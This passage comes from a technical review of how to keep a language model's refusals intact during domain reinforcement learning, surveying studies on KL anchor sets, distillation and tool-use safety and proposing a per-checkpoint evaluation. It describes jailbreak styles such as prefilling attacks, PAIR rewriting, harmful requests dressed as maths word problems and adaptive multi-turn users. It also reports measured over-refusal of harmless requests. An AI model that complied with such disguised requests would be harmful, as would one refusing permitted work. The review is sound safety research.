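The closest RL evidence on replay concerns perception. Phan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles images and text, to reason about images. Training on reasoning alone lowered its score on LISA, a test of finding the part of an image that a question refers to, from 65.1 to 57.6. When they mixed in general data at equal rates, the score was 65.2. Their replay method, RECAP, which also adjusts the weight of each objective, raised it to 67.2.

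One alternative combined replay at equal rates with a KL penalty of β = 0.01. Compared with the same replay without KL, it scored almost the same on LISA but worse on most other tests:

| Test | Replay | Replay with KL |
|---|---|---|
| LISA (finding image regions) | 65.2 | 65.1 |
| MMMU-Pro (reasoning across subjects) | 31.9 | 29.6 |
| MathVision (mathematics) | 22.1 | 18.4 |
| MathVerse (mathematics) | 36.1 | 34.0 |
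| OCRBench v2 (reading text) | 38.1 | 39.6 |

In this experiment, the KL penalty added little protection and slowed the learning of reasoning. But the penalty seems to have covered the reasoning prompts as well as the replayed ones. A penalty on the replayed prompts alone would not have directly restricted the reasoning answers, and might have slowed learning less. The replayed data also came with rewards or correct answers, so training could improve the skills it covered, whereas an anchor set is only meant to preserve existing behaviour. Phan and colleagues did not test refusals.

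Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) placed KL on separate prompts in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*. They studied on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes answers and training reduces the reverse KL from the student to a teacher on those answers. Developers use it to combine the skills of several RL-trained specialists in one model. The student was Qwen3-8B, and the teachers were copies of it trained with GRPO on mathematics.

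GRPO training lowered the teachers' average score on three harder competition tests by 11.4 points, even though it included a KL term with a coefficient of 0.001 on the training prompts. The average for the students that learned from them fell by 8.6 points.

To reduce this loss, Wang, Zhou and colleagues introduced base-preserving replay, which adds coding prompts to the distillation data and uses the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher on those prompts. The added loss term is the reverse KL from the reference policy on prompts outside the main task, as in an anchor loss.

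Compared with plain distillation on GSM8K, the coding prompts improved five of eight scores on tests outside the training distribution. The AIME 2025 score rose from 60.8% to 67.5%, slightly above the original model's 65.8%. That gain is equivalent to two of the 30 problems, averaged over eight attempts at each. GSM8K accuracy fell by 0.18 points. The result is encouraging for anchor losses in general, but the experiment did not use a task reward or test refusals.

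### Distillation on harmful prompts

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing KL on harmful prompts. It measures harmful answers, over-refusal and reasoning, but it uses distillation to make models safer, not to preserve refusals during domain RL.

The OPSA method uses a frozen copy of the model as the teacher and gives only the teacher an extra instruction. The instruction encourages refusal on harmful prompts and helpfulness on harmless ones. The student answers without the instruction, and training reduces the KL between the two models at each token of the student's answer. The loss is an equal mixture of forward and reverse KL. If the teacher had no instruction, it would be the reference policy and the loss would be an anchor loss.

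The student learns nothing unless the instruction changes the teacher's behaviour. Fu and colleagues generated 30 candidate instructions and measured how often each turned an unsafe answer from the frozen model into a safe one. They tested three instructions that did so for between 9% and 78% of prompts, and a higher rate led to a less harmful student in all three models tried.

They compared OPSA with ThinkSafe, a method that uses the same source of prompts but applies SFT to stored answers. For ThinkSafe, the model writes safe answers under an instruction to refuse, and a safety classifier removes the unsafe ones. The table gives averages over three tests of harmfulness, two of over-refusal and five of reasoning:

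| Model | Harmful, SFT | Harmful, OPSA | Over-refusal, SFT | Over-refusal, OPSA | Reasoning, SFT | Reasoning, OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 19.0% | 15.4% | 14.8% | 6.4% | 44.3 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 13.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% | 67.8 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.1% | 1.9% | 8.1% | 6.2% | 83.3 | 86.6 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 42.0% | 32.3% | 13.9% | 6.3% | 57.6 | 60.9 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 10.0% | 8.8% | 8.0% | 4.1% | 71.1 | 71.8 |

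OPSA had better reasoning scores in all five models and fewer harmful answers in four. The exception was Qwen3-8B, which was already almost completely safe after SFT and gave slightly more harmful answers with OPSA. In Qwen3-1.7B, harmful answers fell sharply, but over-refusal more than doubled.

Fu and colleagues attribute the gains to training on fresh answers, but OPSA also compares full distributions, while SFT learns only from the stored token. The instructions may differ too, since OPSA included a search for a strong one. The experiment is therefore better evidence for OPSA as a whole than for KL or fresh answers in particular.

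The results on attacks fit the previous section's account of the first few tokens. On 500 harmful prompts, the KL between the base model and its safety-instructed teacher was concentrated in the first ten tokens of the response. SFT left a considerable gap in those tokens, and OPSA left a smaller one. OPSA worked best against prefilling attacks, which start the model's response with the beginning of a harmful answer. These attacks succeeded 14.3% of the time on R1-Distill-1.5B after SFT and 3.6% after OPSA, and the rate fell to zero on two of the Qwen models. OPSA did worse than SFT on three of the five models against PAIR, in which another model keeps rewriting the request until it works.

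Based on these results, KL on harmful prompts looks practical. It can change refusals substantially with little damage to reasoning, at least when the model isn't being trained on anything else at the same time. In domain RL, the mathematics updates would keep changing the same weights, and Fu and colleagues did not test whether the KL loss could keep refusals steady during those updates.

### What RL studies with safety prompts vary

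Several RL studies include harmful prompts, but they change the reward along with the prompts. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) compares GRPO on a mix of safety and general prompts with GRPO on general prompts alone, using 5,000 prompts for each run. A judge model scores safety only on the safety prompts, so the mixed run adds a safety reward as well as new prompts, and either could cause a difference between the runs.

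*Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) rewards both safety and correct mathematics and uses no KL terms. Sabbaghi and colleagues kept KL at a chosen level in their safety training and did not compare levels.

*Beyond SFT* (2025) compares RL for safety with SFT on safety examples. In one comparison, SFT on the STAR-1 safety examples lowered accuracy on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, from 49.2% to 47.5%, while the RL model scored 49.7%. The RL models were also safer. This is evidence for using a safety reward instead of SFT, but it does not show how much a KL penalty on the same prompts would achieve without the reward.

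There is also a theoretical reason not to assume that KL alone will hold refusals at their original rate. Some RL recipes add an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for varied answers. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) considers prompts on which every rollout earns the same reward, so that only KL and the entropy bonus affect the update. The best policy is then proportional to

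reference(y|x)^α, where α = KL coefficient / (KL coefficient + entropy coefficient)

With an entropy bonus, α is below 1, which makes the distribution flatter than the reference policy's. The theorem concerns prompts where every reachable answer is unsafe, and there the bonus spreads probability over more kinds of unsafe answer. But the same algebra applies to safety prompts with a constant reward. In a simple example, refusals are one outcome, compliant answers are the other, and the reference policy refuses 99% of the time. The best policy then refuses 97.5% of the time if the entropy coefficient is a quarter of the KL coefficient, and 91% if the two are equal. The real drop could be larger, because compliant answers can vary in many more ways than refusals. A team that uses a constant reward on safety prompts should therefore leave those prompts out of the entropy bonus.

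## Which safety prompts does the set need?

An anchor set needs harmful requests in every format the finished model will receive, including some that resemble the domain's problems. It also needs harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The KL penalty directly constrains the model only on prompts in the set, so whether the model refuses other harmful requests depends on how far the protection spreads. It seems to spread well between plain requests in the same style and less well to new formats. Most of the evidence comes from SFT, and none of it tests KL alone on an anchor set.

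### Harmful requests that look like the domain

Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, ran an early test of how far safety examples reach. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K, with or without 2,483 harmful requests paired with safe answers. They then tested it on DirectHarm4, a set of 400 direct harmful requests, and on GSM-Danger, 100 prompts that begin like a GSM8K problem and end with a harmful request. The table shows how often a judge model gave the answer the worst possible harmfulness score:

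| Prompt template | Test | Before | After GSM8K | After GSM8K with safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat | DirectHarm4 | 2.75% | 11.0% | 0.25% |
| Plain chat | GSM-Danger | 4% | 22% | 14% |
| Instruction-style chat | DirectHarm4 | 4.75% | 46.4% | 1.25% |
| Instruction-style chat | GSM-Danger | 4% | 41% | 13% |

Most of the safety examples were single direct requests, like the prompts in DirectHarm4. They removed the whole rise on DirectHarm4 but only part of the rise on GSM-Danger. Every GSM-Danger prompt ends by asking for a social media post that encourages dangerous behaviour such as drunk driving, so the remaining gap probably has more to do with format than with topic. The gap also fits the toy experiment by Azarbal and colleagues, in which the category closest to the retrained one was the hardest to protect.

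*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) used RL to reward models for not refusing under certain conditions. The training prompts included harmful requests reworded as mathematics, and the evaluation scored plain and mathematics-style versions of harmful requests separately. After 60 steps, the models still rarely gave harmful answers to plain StrongREJECT requests. A team that tests only plain requests could therefore miss a loss of refusals on other kinds of requests.

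For a mathematics run, the anchor set should include word problems that end in a harmful request. A medical run needs clinical-sounding questions about how to poison someone, and a coding run needs requests for malware. These prompts most resemble the training data, so the domain updates are likely to change the model's responses to them most.

### Topic and directness

An anchor set drawn from one topic could miss a weakness in another, because a model's refusal rates can vary a good deal by topic. In the 15-category test described in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the open model GPT-OSS-120B refused or redirected 95.0% of harmful requests involving hate speech and harassment but only 72.3% of those about self-harm and suicide.

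The set may need to cover a range of requested actions as well as topics, because the action can matter more than the topic. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, took 147 harmful requests and neutralised the topic, the requested action or the level of detail. They then measured how often seven open models called a web-retrieval tool. Neutralising the action changed the rate by 19 percentage points on average, compared with 8 for the topic and 7 for the detail. The effect of the action varied from −6 to 40 points between models, and tool calls may not behave like written refusals. Still, if a set has ten requests to build a weapon, replacing some of them with requests to buy, hide or use one would probably improve it.

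Ambiguous requests need more coverage than clearly harmful ones. Beam refused or redirected 94.7% of clearly harmful requests but 83.4% of harmful requests with an unclear or seemingly benign purpose. KL is also less sensitive to changes in the refusal rate on ambiguous prompts. If refusals fall from 99% to 90%, reverse KL is at least 0.14 nats, but if they fall from 83% to 74%, the minimum is about 0.03, roughly a fifth as much for the same nine-point drop. A team could include more ambiguous prompts or set a lower KL limit for each of them.

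### Harmless look-alikes

A KL penalty on harmful prompts does almost nothing to prevent over-refusal. If a model goes from refusing these prompts 99% of the time to refusing them every time, the KL is only 0.01 nats, even if the model has also begun to refuse harmless questions with similar words. The set therefore needs some harmless questions of this kind, such as which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. If the reference policy refuses such a question 5% of the time and the trained model refuses it half the time, the reverse KL on that question is at least 0.83 nats.

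Good look-alikes have the same subject as a harmful prompt, but the user wants something different. Nawal and colleagues made some by keeping the topic and the web page but changing the goal to something protective or educational, such as fact-checking. Six of their seven models called the tool for at least 99.7% of these requests, so the topic alone did not stop these models from calling it.

Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones matter even more when the model is rewarded for its responses to the safety prompts. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) reports that safety training often makes models less helpful on harmless prompts, and that RL methods that teach a model to reason about malicious intent only partly reduce the problem. Beam's safety tasks included one harmless task for every five harmful ones, and its compliance with harmless requests still fell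 during RL. A larger share of harmless tasks might have helped, but the report does not compare ratios.

The choice of prompts also depends on whether they carry a reward. Beam's developers dropped tasks that the model already handled reliably, to focus training on unsolved ones. An unrewarded anchor set should keep such tasks, because its purpose is to preserve good behaviour. It should leave out harmful prompts that the reference policy answers and harmless look-alikes that it refuses, because the KL penalty would preserve those mistakes.

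### Templates, language and long reasoning

Safety examples written in one prompt template protect the model less when a prompt uses another. After Lyu and colleagues trained a model with safety examples in the plain chat template, it gave harmful answers to 14% of GSM-Danger prompts in that template and 28% in the instruction-style template. The anchor set should therefore use both the finished product's template, including its system prompt, and the domain prompts' template.

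A safety prompt also worked better in these experiments when the fine-tuning data left it out. With Llama 2's recommended safety prompt in both fine-tuning and testing, the model gave harmful answers to 18.1% of DirectHarm4 requests. With the prompt only in testing, the rate fell to 1.1%, but GSM8K accuracy also fell, from 33.5% to 30.0%. A domain RL team could try the same approach by leaving the safety prompt out of the mathematics batch and including it in the anchor set, but the experiments used only SFT.

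There is less evidence about the language of the prompts. Nawal and colleagues tested only English requests and warn that the rates may differ in other languages. Beam's developers removed conversations with non-English text from part of the alignment data because they intended the model mainly for English. A team that serves users in Spanish or Hindi should check that the reference policy refuses in those languages before adding translated prompts, since the KL penalty can preserve only refusals that already exist.

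For reasoning models, the set should cover the reasoning lengths that users can select. As described earlier, a longer chain of thought can lead the same model to comply more often. Beam's refusal results were similar across reasoning settings, but it was less consistent about admitting ignorance. Before RL, when it reasoned more, it gave wrong answers to 41% of the factual questions on which it had abstained with little reasoning. After RL that rewarded abstaining over guessing, it did so on 12% of such questions. The questions were harmless, so these results show only that a model can decline at one reasoning length and answer at another, and that training can reduce the difference.

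### From chat to tool use

A model that refuses a harmful request in chat will often still act on it when it has tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on matching requests with and without tools, in finance, healthcare, education and law. Twenty fixed rules flagged unsafe calls, such as a request for protected health data or a transfer without the required approval. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe call when it had tools. The requests used with tools also named specific tools, so the wording may account for some of the difference.

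The two responses can occur together. Nawal and colleagues found that 33.6% of the tool calls models made for harmful requests were accompanied by a written refusal. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) reports a similar failure when models control robots, though it used few trials per condition and only one wording per task.

Training on chat refusals sometimes helps with tools. Nawal and colleagues fine-tuned each of their seven models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless instructions with ordinary answers. None of the examples contained a tool call. In three models, tool calls for harmful requests fell while calls for harmless ones stayed at 95% or more:

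| Model | Calls for harmful requests, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70% | 51% |
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 30% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 90% | 28% |

The other four models lost some or all of their normal tool use. Two stopped calling the tool for harmless requests, one produced repeated tool-call tokens, and one called the tool for only 81% of harmless requests. These results, each from one SFT run, suggest that chat prompts give partial protection at best. Even the successful models made many calls for harmful requests.

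The search agents that Yang and colleagues trained with RL still refused plain harmful requests but behaved much less safely once they had started to search. An agent's anchor set should therefore include tool definitions, earlier tool calls and their results, and the KL should be computed on the model's next action. The set should also include harmless tool tasks. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes AgentAlign, which combines refusals of harmful agentic requests with examples of harmless multi-step tool use. It also describes an RL method that trains agents to carry out harmless requests, refuse malicious ones and ask for confirmation before sensitive actions.

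Safety learned on tool tasks may be fairly durable. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) trained models with DPO on simulated tool tasks and found that safety training largely survived later helpfulness training. But across all training setups, safer models were generally less helpful, and training on both goals at once did not avoid this trade-off.

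A fixed conversation can also miss failures that develop over several turns. Beam never took the unsafe action when tests placed it at a fixed point in a tool task, but it complied in 14.5% of cases when a simulated malicious user could adapt over up to 15 turns. GPT-OSS-120B took the unsafe action in 0.9% of the fixed tests and complied in 47.0% of the adaptive ones. The two tests used different scenarios and scoring, so the extra turns don't explain the whole gap. An anchor set can include saved conversations from different stages of such attacks, but the team also needs live conversations to test the trained model.

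### What published RL recipes include

Some recipes use RL only on prompts whose responses a program can check. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) lists GSM8K, MATH and prompts with explicit constraints, none of which are safety prompts. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an RL stage in which every prompt has an automatic correctness check, a requirement that would exclude most open-ended safety prompts.

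Other recipes add safety prompts with a reward:

- *Rufus-Air* (2026) includes a late stage on prompts from HH-RLHF, a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness preferences. A general reward model scores the answers.
- *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes RL over several stages, with safety data in the later ones. This data includes attack prompts written by testers, safety preferences and questions about the model's identity.
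- Beam's safety tasks are mostly single requests, with some multi-turn chats, jailbreaks and tool tasks. The judge also sees the context it needs, such as the earlier conversation or the intent behind a disguised request.

When the developers of A.X K2 trained one capability at a time, the model often got worse at behaviours left out of that stage, and they give this as a reason for mixing. This supports the worry about domain RL, but it doesn't show that refusals were among the behaviours that got worse.

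Safety scores from before and after RL are available for two of the recipes. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that its 405-billion-parameter model averaged 87.7 over six safety tests after SFT, 85.5 after DPO and 86.7 after RLVR. RLVR did not lower the average, although the score on an individual test could have fallen. Beam refused more harmful requests and complied with fewer harmless ones as RL progressed. After the later distillation stage, refusals were still about 3.5% higher than before RL in relative terms, and compliance was about 1.6% lower.

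### A check at each checkpoint

A domain team can test an anchor set's coverage with prompts held out of training. For example, a team training a mathematics model that will also have a search tool could choose eight harm topics and five formats: plain requests, ambiguous requests, mathematics problems, multi-turn chats and tool tasks. Ten harmful prompts and ten harmless look-alikes for each combination of topic and format would make 800 prompts.

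The two sets must not overlap. *Olmo 3* (2025) searched part of its training data for passages that matched any of its benchmarks and removed them. Beam's developers used a stricter similarity threshold when a training example resembled a test example than when it resembled other training data. Text matching can miss a paraphrase, so the team should also keep all versions of one scenario in the same set. Leaving one or two topics out of the anchor set would show how far its protection extends to topics it doesn't cover.

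At each checkpoint, the model writes five answers to every prompt, which gives 400 answers to harmful prompts in each format. With that many answers, a fall in refusals from 99% to 95% is more than three standard errors. With one answer per prompt, it would be only about 1.5. If refusals have 50 tokens and answers to look-alikes have 500, the check generates 1.1 million tokens, less than 5% of the tokens in one training step with 8,192 rollouts of 3,000 tokens.

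The team then records four measurements for each format:

- **Refusal** is the share of harmful prompts that the model declines or redirects to safe help. Incoherent answers should count separately. Beam's judge, which makes these distinctions, agreed with the majority of human raters on 91.5% of 600 answers.
- **Over-refusal** is the share of look-alikes that the model declines.
- **KL** is forward KL on stored answers from the reference policy, computed separately for harmful prompts and look-alikes.
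- **Tool behaviour** covers unsafe calls, harmful answers without a call and normal calls for harmless tasks. In Nawal and colleagues' tests, Mistral-7B called the tool for only 7.8% of harmful requests but gave harmful answers to 67.2%, mostly without using it.

With invented numbers, part of the record might look like this:

| Measurement | Start | Step 200 | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL on the anchor set (nats) | 0 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
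| Refusal, plain requests | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Refusal, mathematics-style requests | 96% | 92% | 80% |
| KL, mathematics-style requests (nats) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Over-refusal, all look-alikes | 5% | 5% | 6% |

Here the anchor loss works on its own prompts, but its protection does not extend to the mathematics-style requests. The team should return to an earlier checkpoint and add new prompts in that format to the anchor set. Moving the failed prompts themselves into the anchor set would spoil the test, because the model would then be trained on them. If KL had also risen on the anchor set, a larger λ would be the more natural remedy. If over-refusal had risen instead, the team would need more look-alikes or a weaker safety reward.

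A rise in KL can be an early sign that a model is becoming less safe, but there is no universal safe limit. When Sabbaghi and colleagues fine-tuned safety-trained models on GSM8K with many settings, safety fell as KL per token grew, and larger models lost less safety. A team therefore has to compare KL with refusals in its own model. If KL rises while refusals hold steady, the change may only be in wording, so the team should read a sample of the answers before changing the run.

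The held-out set becomes a less independent test each time the team uses its results to choose a checkpoint or adjust λ. A second set, used only once on the final model, would avoid this problem.
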